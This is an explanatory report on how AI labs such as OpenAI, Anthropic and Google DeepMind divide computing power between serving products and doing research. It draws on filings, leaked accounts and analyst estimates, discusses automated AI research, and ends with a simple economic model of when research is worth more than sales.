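# How AI labs divide computing power between current products and preparing for superintelligence

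## What does an AI lab use its computing power for?

AI labs are companies that develop the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Labs need compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips housed in data centers by the hundred thousand, both to build a model and to run it each time somebody uses it. Serving customers earns money now, while research may lead to a better model and, if some forecasts hold, eventually to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Labs do not have enough chips to do as much of both as they would like.

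Analysts count compute in chips, in electric power or in dollars. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. OpenAI, for example, had 1.9 gigawatts (1,900 megawatts) of data-center capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 gigawatts a year earlier. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts that at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Press reports put OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 at $16 billion, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses as a cross-check. If capacity grew evenly over the year, it averaged 1.25 gigawatts, and each megawatt cost OpenAI roughly $13 million for the year.

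These conversions are rough. H100-equivalents are based on a chip's peak speed, and real work falls well short of it. A dollar also buys less calculation in some uses than in others. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. In a large training run, by contrast, engineers keep the chips busy.

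### One chip and its possible jobs

When a chip in a lab's rented data center serves customers, it and neighbouring chips hold a finished model in memory. The model answers questions one token, or fragment of text, at a time, a process called inference. Business customers and developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models were using 15 billion tokens a minute by late March 2026, up from six billion in October, according to *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times. Product compute is compute that runs finished models for outside users, whether or not they pay. All other compute is research compute.

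The lab could give the chip to a researcher who thinks a change to the training method will let a model learn more from the same data. She trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and compares them. If the change helps, she repeats the test with larger models before the lab uses it in a large training run. Some of these tests end up producing full models that the lab never releases.

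At other times the chip joins a final training run, the run that produces a released model. It works in step with tens of thousands of other chips, typically for about three months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that Astra, which OpenAI announced in September 2026, was its first model to train on more than 100,000 chips. Final training runs took less than half of research spending at all three companies that Denain and Wu examined, though they get most of the public attention.

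The chip can also run a finished model to produce synthetic data, which is material for training the next model, such as practice problems with worked solutions. This is inference, just as serving a customer is, but the text is used for training. Much of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the lab rewards its successes, is also inference.

Finally, the lab can use the chip to run AI agents for its own staff. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, for instance by writing code, running it and fixing what breaks. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An agent uses chips both to run its model and to run the experiments it launches.

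### Why the uses compete

Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* covers the prospectus in detail. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the amount it has in any month depends on earlier decisions. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* notes that the company has to book much of this capacity before it knows what customers will want. Under several of its largest contracts, it owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the chips.

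How far ahead a lab must order depends on how much it wants to add. Epoch AI estimated the lead times in 2025:

| What has to happen | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips from a cloud company | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data center | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant for it | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
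| Upgrade a chip factory | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year. Some builders are much faster than these estimates. Elon Musk's lab xAI, now part of SpaceX, finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days. Others face delays even after the chips arrive. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025, though it had cut that to weeks by the end of the year.

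In the short term, more compute for one use means less for another. At the end of 2025, Brockman complained in a video that demand for products such as image generation made it hard for OpenAI to launch features and invest in research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. A few months later, OpenAI scrapped its video app Sora, partly to free chips for coding and business products. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of "very tough trades". The Sora decision moved chips between products, so it is stronger evidence of scarce compute than of a shift toward research.

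A single lab can change how much computing power it has much more easily than the whole industry can. It can get chips quickly by paying extra to rent them from someone who already has them. In 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. By late November chips had started to become easier to rent. SpaceX had cut its asking rents for small clusters of recent Nvidia chips by 20 to 35 percent, and Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older ones, according to a roundup by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some smaller developers had spare capacity to rent out. When a lab can rent chips in or out like this, using them for an hour of research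 means giving up what they would have earned in that hour from customers or a tenant.

It is less clear how freely labs move chips between uses from day to day. In a 2025 exchange in the newsletter ChinaTalk, the compute researcher Lennart Heim described constant competition for compute inside labs, where more for research leaves less for deployment. A reader objected that each research team gets a budget in advance and queues enough experiments to use all of it. Both accounts could be true if the competition happens when managers set the budgets.

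According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, a big training run needs a large, centralized site, but inference does not. A lab that serves customers from many scattered sites therefore cannot easily pool them for a final training run. It can still use them to run small experiments and agents and to generate synthetic data.

The make of chip also matters, because software that runs well on one kind may fail on another. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recalls bugs that affected Anthropic's models only when they ran on Google's chips.

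A lab doesn't control all the chips that run its models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centers, and Epoch AI estimates that counting those chips would raise OpenAI's compute by about a quarter. OpenAI gets a share of the revenue, but it cannot reassign the chips to its researchers.

### Where product and research overlap

Chip time is harder to sort by purpose than by whether it serves outsiders or the lab itself. A final training run counts as research, but the lab sells the resulting model. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. By that account, a good part of its training bill is a cost of future sales. When Stratechery asked Brockman whether Astra was a model release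 or a product release, he said the two "blur together".

Research also makes products cheaper to run. After ChatGPT's launch in 2022 overwhelmed OpenAI's servers, engineers moved faster code from research into the product. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency. Efficiency gains also free chips for other work.

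Deployment helps research in turn, because customers' use gives a lab information that it could not easily produce itself. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 users of its programming tool, Claude Code, to learn how people direct an agent through technical work and who succeeds at it. This study of usage is good evidence that deployment yields data, but only indirect evidence that the data improve the next model.

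### Automated AI research

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers. Epoch AI's scale for it runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, devises and tests a solution, and puts it into use with no human involved. In September 2026, Anthropic applied the scale to its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It found that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1 percent in March. "Led" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reported that Claude had not reached AL5 in any of the work. The figures come from a prototype index that Anthropic built from its own internal records.

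Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes an example of such work, in which AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent over 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

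Some people expect automated research to lead quickly to superintelligence. Their reasoning goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a present-day version. Suppose a lab has AI as good as its own researchers. It runs many copies on the chips it already has, and they find better training methods. The lab uses those methods to train a new model, which takes about three months. The new model is a better researcher, and the cycle repeats. No step requires a new data center or chip factory, so the cycle can run much faster than the supply of chips can grow. It speeds up only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles what the software can do with a given amount of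 compute; otherwise progress jumps once and then slows. Forethought puts the odds of a speed-up at about even, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely but says one could happen if judgment about which problems are worth pursuing doesn't improve with scale, or if chips and energy run short.

Automation also changes how much extra chips help research. Anthropic notes that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still takes compute. If a lab depends on human researchers, extra chips can sit unused because people don't have enough ideas to test. If AI can supply ideas too, the lab can use extra chips to run more AI researchers as well as more experiments, though how much this would speed up research is disputed.

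### What "preparing for the transition" can mean

The transition is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence and the economy changes with it. When people talk about a lab preparing for it, they usually mean research to reach superintelligence before rivals do. Most of the economic argument about moving compute away from products concerns this kind of research, because the lab must give up sales now for a larger gain later. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan of this kind. He summarizes its core as "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to competitors if it fails. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic adds that its "compute multipliers", methods that get more out of the same chips, build on one another, and that Claude will eventually discover them by itself.

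Preparing for superintelligence can also mean research on making the transition safe, such as how to monitor AI systems and keep them acting as their developers intend. This research uses the same chips as model development, and Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the two compete for them. The line between safety and capability work is also hard to draw. Anthropic reported that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute in a sample week, but according to Soni, it classed work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

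A lab might also prepare by securing computing power before AI can do the research. If a research cycle takes three months and a very large data center takes two or three years to build, a lab that waits until AI is capable before ordering chips will get them too late. A lab that orders early can use the chips to serve customers, pay for them with the revenue, and move them to research once research is worth more. This works at least for agents, small experiments, and other work that runs well on the same hardware. Until it switches, the lab would be hard to distinguish from one that cared only about sales.

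## How do labs divide their compute today?

Labs do not regularly publish how much of their compute goes to products and how much to research. Until 2026, outsiders relied mostly on figures that labs had shown investors and reporters later obtained. Stock-market filings now give firmer numbers for a few labs. Nearly all of these figures are shares of spending. Shares of chips could differ, because a lab may pay twice as much for one chip as for a similar one.

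### Where OpenAI's compute went in 2024

Much of the discussion starts from Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and about $2 billion on compute for inference. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September of that year, so they include a projection for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the cost of the research compute over "multiple years" in its books, so it must have spent more than $1 billion. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. On that assumption, research and development took 74 percent of OpenAI's compute spending. Assuming three years would raise this only to 77 percent.

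OpenAI's audited accounts leaked in June 2026, and the Financial Times verified them. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports that in 2024 OpenAI had $7.81 billion of research and development expenses and $2.65 billion of "cost of revenue", the expense of delivering what it sold. Research and development expenses also include salaries, and cost of revenue can include more than chips. Each of Epoch AI's numbers is below the corresponding total.

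Final training runs accounted for only about $500 million of the $5 billion. Epoch AI had no bill for these runs, so it estimated their cost. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For example, 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 an hour would cost about $350 million. For most other models, it started from the number of calculations that training required. Those estimates have wide ranges, and the high estimate for the video model Sora Turbo is a hundred times the low one.

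To see whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu looked at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese labs that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both had to disclose what they spent on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of calculations each model needed, the chips' peak speed, how much of that speed was used, and the rental price. For example, a run that needs a trillion trillion calculations would take about 1.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800 chips working at a quarter of their peak speed, or about 250 trillion calculations a second per chip. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $2.2 million.

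Final runs accounted for 23 percent of research and development compute at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, compared with just under 10 percent at OpenAI. Denain and Wu had wondered whether labs behind the frontier could skip experiments by copying what had worked for the leaders, leaving more of their budget for final runs. Of the two labs, only MiniMax fits that idea, and its figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would fall to about 12 percent, but that is an underestimate because the total still includes research spending on those models.

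The same two filings also show the split between research and products. Epoch AI found that MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025, so research made up 79 percent of its compute spending. Z.ai spent $183 million on research and development compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of that year, which put research at 95 percent. Z.ai's revenue in that period was only $27 million, so it had few customers to serve. A high research share is normal for a young lab and does not by itself mean the lab is preparing for superintelligence.

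### Audited and filed figures for the largest labs

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, which would be a large shift toward products in one year. The audited accounts suggest a smaller shift. According to Zitron, OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main supplier of compute, $17.2 billion in 2025. It booked $10.59 billion of this (62 percent) as research and development and $6.05 billion (35 percent) as cost of revenue. Most of the rest, $527 million, went under sales and marketing. If that paid for serving free ChatGPT users, the product share was 38 percent.

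These figures are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which puts OpenAI's entire cloud bill for 2025 at $16.3 billion, including about $8 billion for research. OpenAI paid Microsoft alone more than $10 billion under research and development. Its total payments to Microsoft also exceeded Epoch AI's figure for all its cloud suppliers combined, so some of the money probably bought something other than rented chips. If OpenAI booked that other spending as cost of revenue, research took more than 62 percent of the compute it rented from Microsoft; if it booked the spending as research, the share was lower. The audited ratio still deserves more weight than the even split, but it covers only one supplier.

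Anthropic's 2026 prospectus is better evidence because it covers all of the company's compute spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Its cost of revenue, which covers paying customers, was $2.38 billion, or 27 percent of that total. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. By that estimate, products accounted for no more than 34 percent of the spending, which leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

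A year earlier, Anthropic's compute bill was $2.33 billion. Serving paying customers cost $1.02 billion and free access cost up to $119 million, so the product share was at most 49 percent. All the product shares are upper limits, since some of the cost of revenue may not be compute. The research side includes everything left over, including any use of Claude by Anthropic's own staff for work such as reading legal contracts.

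Anthropic's cost of serving customers does not include the cut that cloud companies take when they sell Claude to their own customers. Anthropic books these fees under sales, marketing and partnerships, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Including them could have distorted the comparison, because the cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

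The prospectus also provides a check on earlier estimates. Using press reports, Epoch AI had estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a 60–40 split. It calculated the inference figure from reports that Anthropic kept 40 percent of its $4.5 billion in sales after serving costs. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts the filed total at $7.33 billion, so Epoch's total of $6.8 billion was about 7 percent too low. That is fairly close for an estimate based on second-hand figures, but the comparison tests only the total, not the split.

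### Labs inside larger companies

At Google and Meta, the AI lab first has to get compute from its parent company, and Epoch AI's data on who uses AI chips mostly cover this first step. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind's models used 35 percent of that half, since businesses access Google's Gemini models through Google Cloud, and that DeepMind used 57 percent of the other half for research and consumer products. Together, that is 46 percent of the total, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

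The same group estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million at that time, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's lab 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million. The five labs together had about 6 million of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were operating worldwide.

Two estimates suggest how DeepMind divides its share of Google's compute, but both are too rough to rely on. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported spending almost $17 billion in 2025 on "Alphabet-level activities", mostly shared AI research. From this, Epoch AI infers that DeepMind used roughly a million H100-equivalents for research, or a little over 60 percent of its compute. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40 percent of all Google's compute, which would be closer to 90 percent of what Epoch AI thinks DeepMind had.

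Meta's chips also run recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab uses about half of the company's compute, with a range from a third to four-fifths, but does not estimate how the lab's share is split between research and products.

SpaceX has a third use for its chips, renting them to Anthropic. The contract runs through May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison. The deal has grown from $1.25 billion a month to what Tom's Hardware puts at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. After the first months of 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could then take the chips back for its own research fairly quickly.

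### Two estimates from mid-2026

In July 2026, the blogger and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that inference had risen from about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to "closer to 50% if not higher". He took the 2024 figure from Epoch AI but gave no source for the newer one, and he had given himself two hours to write the post.

A month later he interviewed Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis and no relation, in the podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. Dylan Patel said that labs had been putting 50 percent of their compute into research, 10 percent into development and 40 percent into inference. By research he means testing ideas, such as a new model design or a different mix of training data, and by development he means the training run for an actual model. Counting both as research gives a research share of 60 percent.

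Dylan Patel's 10 percent for development is a share of all compute, equal to a sixth of the research side, while Epoch AI's 10 percent for OpenAI is a share of research spending, so the two figures match less well than they seem to. Patel's own example also implies a smaller number. He said that the main training stage for Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. For a lab with two gigawatts, that is less than a tenth of its compute during the run and less than 2 percent over a year. To reach 10 percent over a year, a lab would have to do several such runs and a good deal of later training.

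The two estimates of inference's share of compute were made a month apart, which is too short a time to explain the ten-point gap between them. They could differ because Dwarkesh Patel was writing about OpenAI, while Dylan Patel described labs in general and took his example from Anthropic. OpenAI serves around a billion people, so it may well need a larger share of its compute for products.

The split also depends on whose chips one counts. Dylan Patel includes the Amazon chips that run Anthropic's models for Amazon's customers. Epoch AI leaves out the Microsoft chips that run OpenAI's models, which would add about a quarter to OpenAI's total. If OpenAI uses 40 percent of its own compute for products, counting Microsoft's chips too would raise that share to 52 percent (65 units out of 125). That would close the gap, though Dwarkesh Patel probably didn't mean this, because his 2024 figure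 excludes Microsoft's chips. The two men may not disagree much, since Dwarkesh Patel used 60 percent for training as the starting point of a hypothetical in the interview, before Dylan Patel gave his split.

Both estimates of inference are higher than the filed figures. Anthropic's product share was at most 34 percent in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft in 2025 suggest a share of 35 to 38 percent. The estimates may count agents that work for a lab's own staff as inference, while Anthropic's figures count them as research, or the estimates may be too high. For Anthropic, at least, the filed figure is the one to use.

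| Lab | Period | Research share | Product share | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 34% | Prospectus, with an estimate for free use |
| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | at least 51% | at most 49% | Prospectus, with an estimate for free use |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | 79% | 21% | Stock-market filing |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | 95% | 5% | Stock-market filing |
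| OpenAI, payments to Microsoft only | 2025 | 62% | 35–38% | Leaked audited accounts |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 60% | 40% | Estimate from press reports |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about 50% | about 50% | Estimate from reported figures |
| OpenAI | 2024 | 74% | 26% | Estimate from leaked investor documents |
| Labs in general | August 2026 | 60% | 40% | Industry analyst's estimate |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | 50% or less | 50% or more | Blogger's estimate |

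### Which way the split is moving

Anthropic shifted its compute spending toward research between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. This is the clearest change in the data because the figures for both periods come from the same method. Spending on compute to serve paying customers more than doubled, while spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold. Revenue grew fourteenfold, so each dollar spent on serving customers brought in far more. Tom's Hardware reports that revenue per dollar of total compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

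Anthropic also told investors that customers had consistently wanted more compute than it had. It could have served more of them by taking chips from research, yet about two-thirds of its compute spending went to uses other than serving customers. Unsuitable chips or poorly timed contracts may explain some of this, but a company that cared only about this year's sales would probably have used more of its compute to serve customers.

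Most of the change seems to have come in 2025. If research took 60 percent of compute over the whole year, as the press-based estimate suggests, and 51 percent in the first half, then it took about 64 percent in the second half, close to the 66 percent of early 2026. This calculation mixes a press estimate with figures from filings, so it is only a rough guide to the timing.

OpenAI, by contrast, appears to have devoted a smaller share of its compute to research in 2025 than in 2024, but it is unclear how much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the share fell by more than 20 percentage points. The audited accounts give no comparable split of compute for 2024, only broader expense lines. Research and development made up 75 percent of research and development and cost of revenue combined in 2024, and 72 percent in 2025. Those lines also include salaries and other costs, which could hide a larger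 change in compute. For 2026 there are only outside estimates, and OpenAI has postponed its stock-market listing until 2027.

Anthropic's latest figures do not show whether its own shift toward research has continued, as Dylan Patel believes it has. The company reported compute costs of $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026 in an amended prospectus filed on November 2, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Subtracting the first half's costs leaves almost $9.9 billion for the third quarter, more than in the previous six months. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, so revenue per dollar of compute fell to about $1.72.

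More research could explain that fall, because experiments bring in no immediate sales, but so could higher rents. About $5 billion of the quarter's compute was short-term capacity, which costs much more than capacity under Anthropic's long contracts. If it cost twice as much, all of the quarter's compute would have cost about $7.4 billion at long-contract prices, and revenue per dollar would have risen to about $2.30.

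Slower sales growth is another possible cause. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, then grew by less than 50% in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is close to saturation. Anthropic would then have chips to spare for research, so its research share could rise even if its view of superintelligence had not changed.

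## When is research worth more to a lab than sales?

Anthropic moved compute toward research while its revenue grew fourteenfold. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep doing this because serving customers has become so profitable. He told Dwarkesh Patel in August 2026 that he expects the share of a lab's compute used for customer inference to keep shrinking, and that most people instead expect it to take up most of the compute.

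Patel's argument rests on revenue per megawatt, which is yearly sales divided by the megawatts of compute that serve customers. He puts the cost of a megawatt at $10–15 million a year. If a lab earns $50 million from it, the lab can spend the difference on research. As revenue per megawatt rises, sales from a smaller share of the chips can pay for the rest. The lab could leave 40 percent of its compute on products and pay out the growing profit in dividends, or it could "go build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can). Patel thinks executives and boards would choose AGI because they expect it to be far more profitable, though he doubts they have done the calculation.

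A lab covers its compute bill when the share of its compute used for products equals the cost of a megawatt divided by the revenue from a megawatt used for products. At a cost of $13 million per megawatt, that share is 40 percent if a product megawatt earns $32.5 million, 26 percent at $50 million and 13 percent at $100 million.

Labs also have costs other than compute. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of close to $1 billion on $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. It earned $2.08 per dollar spent on compute that quarter, so it needed about $1.90 to break even. A lab with similar overheads that earns $50 million per megawatt used for products would need to use about half its compute for them. If a lab triples its compute every year and pays next year's compute bill from this year's sales, it needs three times the share that would cover this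 year's bill. At $50 million per megawatt, that is 78 percent of its compute, even before overheads. Outside investors have covered the shortfall so far.

### What a megawatt earns

In the same conversation, Dylan Patel put labs' revenue at $30–40 million per megawatt "today", said Anthropic's had gone as high as $50 million, and later gave a figure of more than $60 million.

We can check this against figures from Anthropic's prospectus. In the first half of 2026, the company had $16.29 billion in revenue and spent at most $3.02 billion on compute for paying and free users, according to Tom's Hardware. That is $5.40 of revenue per dollar spent on this compute, or about $70 million a year per megawatt if a megawatt costs $13 million a year. Partner fees and marketing took about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue, which leaves $57 million per megawatt. If a megawatt cost $10 million or $15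 million a year instead, Anthropic would have $44 million or $65 million left.

OpenAI probably earns less per megawatt than Anthropic. AI After Hours' *OpenAI vs Anthropic* roughly calculates this by dividing each lab's revenue, at its April 2026 pace, by all of its compute. The result is about $21 million per megawatt for Anthropic and $12 million to $13 million for OpenAI. If products took 34 percent of Anthropic's compute and 38 percent of OpenAI's, each megawatt used for products earned about $63 million at Anthropic and $33 million at OpenAI. The gap could be smaller, because the newsletter relied on OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's compute. Still, $50 million per megawatt used for products looks reasonable for Anthropic and high for OpenAI.

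Two years earlier, Anthropic's sales could not have paid for any research. Its gross margin in 2024 was minus 94 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*, so it received only 52 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent serving paying customers. That figure rose to $1.14 in the first half of 2025 and $6.84 a year later.

Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) estimate in *AI Value Capture* that Anthropic's margin on inference rose from 38 percent to over 70 percent in the first months of 2026, and they attribute the rise so far to lower serving costs. In their tests of an open model, software improvements alone let the same Nvidia chip produce about 14 times as many tokens per second. They think Anthropic's margin on its Opus models went up even though it cut their price by two-thirds in late 2025.

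### What the lab gives up

Higher revenue per megawatt also makes research more expensive, because a lab gives up that revenue on every megawatt it moves to research. Dwarkesh Patel gave Dylan Patel the example of a lab that has 20 gigawatts and earns $100 billion from each gigawatt that serves customers. Raising its research share from 60 to 70 percent would move 2 gigawatts away from customers and give up $200 billion of sales. Dwarkesh Patel wondered how the lab's shareholders would react.

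Dwarkesh Patel's estimate of $200 billion in lost sales is probably too high. It is correct only if the last gigawatt earns as much as the average one, but a lab that has to turn customers away would normally drop the least valuable work first. Suppose that sales are proportional to the square root of product compute. Cutting that compute from eight gigawatts to six would then reduce sales by 13 percent, from $800 billion to $693 billion. That loss of $107 billion is about half of Patel's estimate.

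*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models how a lab should divide its chips. Gan makes the same square-root assumption about the value customers get from a lab's services. Nobody has published a measurement of how much a lab's sales fall when it takes compute away from customers.

A lab can also shift its split toward research without taking chips away from products. If its compute triples in a year and its product share falls from 40 to 30 percent, product compute still grows 2.25-fold. Sales would then grow more slowly, which is easier to defend to shareholders than a fall.

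### A model with two uses

A small model can show when the loss is worth it. Suppose a lab puts a share s of its compute into research and the rest, 1 − s, into products. Let A be what it would earn from sales if it used all its compute for products. Let V be what it would eventually gain if it used all its compute for research, with both amounts in today's money. The lab's total gain is

A(1 − s)^a + V s^a

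where a is between 0 and 1. The exponent a sets how fast returns diminish. Doubling the compute for one use multiplies its gain by 2^a, so the gain rises by 41 percent if a is 0.5. If a is close to 1, the gain nearly doubles. If a is close to 0, it barely changes.

The lab does best when the marginal return, meaning what one more unit of compute adds, is the same in both uses. If research had the higher marginal return, the lab could gain by moving a chip from products to research. The marginal return is aA(1 − s)^(a−1) for products and aV s^(a−1) for research. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

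s/(1 − s) = (V/A)^(1/(1−a))

At a = 0.5, the exponent on the right is 2, so if research is worth twice as much as sales, the lab should put four times as much compute into research as into products. The table shows the best research share for three values of a.

| V/A | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 80% | 97% |
| 10 | 96% | 99% | over 99.9% |

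When returns diminish slowly, a lab puts nearly all its compute into research even if research has only a modest advantage over sales. V depends on how much the lab expects to gain after the transition and on how much its research improves its chances of getting there.

Sales never fall to zero in this model because the first few chips on products are so valuable. With a = 0.5, the first 1 percent of compute earns 10 percent of A, since it serves the customers who will pay the most. If V is ten times A and the other 99 percent of compute is already on research, moving this 1 percent there too would add only 5 percent of A, so the lab should keep it on products.

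This result depends on diminishing returns from sales. If sales rose in direct proportion to compute while research kept a = 0.5, the lab should stop selling once V reached twice A. The formula also leaves out fixed costs. A lab with 1 percent of its chips on products would still need engineers and salespeople, so below some share it might do better to close the product. The formula also omits a reason to keep selling, which is that customers provide money and data for research.

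### Testing Dylan Patel's conclusion

Higher revenue per megawatt is, on its own, a reason to do less research. If customers start paying twice as much for the same work and nothing else changes, A doubles and V/A halves. If V/A was 2, it falls to 1, and the best research share drops from 80 to 50 percent.

Dylan Patel's conclusion can still hold for a lab that is short of money. For example, a lab might have to pay for its chips from sales and just manage it with 40 percent of them on products. If the prices it charges double, it needs only half its former sales volume. When a is 0.5, it can get that volume from a quarter of its former product chips, or 10 percent of the total.

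The lab's response depends on how much it values research. If V was ten times A before the price rise, the lab wanted a research share of 99 percent but could afford only 60. It now wants 96 percent and can afford 90, so its research share rises by 30 points. If V was only twice A, the lab wanted 80 percent before the rise and wants 50 percent now, so it moves chips back to customers. Patel's argument therefore works for leaders who already think research is worth far more than sales and have been held back by a lack of money.

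The reason revenue per megawatt rises also matters. If software lets each chip produce twice as many tokens, the lab can serve more customers, but the additional customers pay less. At a = 0.5, A rises by 41 percent instead of doubling. The same software speeds up the agents and reinforcement learning that a lab runs for research, so V could rise by a similar amount and leave the best split roughly unchanged. By this reasoning, the cheaper serving that Nishball and colleagues describe gives a lab little reason to shift computing power toward products.

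Better models also raise both V and A. A model that writes better software sells for a higher price and is also better at AI research. At a lab with enough money, the research share grows only if V grows faster than A.

Anthropic has behaved as though that were happening. With a = 0.5, its research share of about 51 percent in early 2025 was the best choice if V/A was 1.0, and its share of 66 percent a year later was the best choice if V/A had risen to 1.4. Over that year, Anthropic's earnings grew fourteenfold while the share of compute behind them shrank, which implies that A grew about 17-fold. V would therefore have had to grow about 23-fold. Part of the growth in both comes from Anthropic having more compute. The calculation assumes that Anthropic was free to choose its split, but a simpler explanation for the shift is that the company could not afford the split it wanted in early 2025.

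### Selling now to do more research later

A lab that wants to do as much research as possible might still start by selling. If a megawatt used for sales earns $50 million in a year and another megawatt costs $13 million, the revenue from one megawatt this year can buy about 3.8 megawatts of research next year. The lab pays for the first megawatt whether it sells or does research. Selling first is better as long as a megawatt of research next year is worth more than 26 percent of one today.

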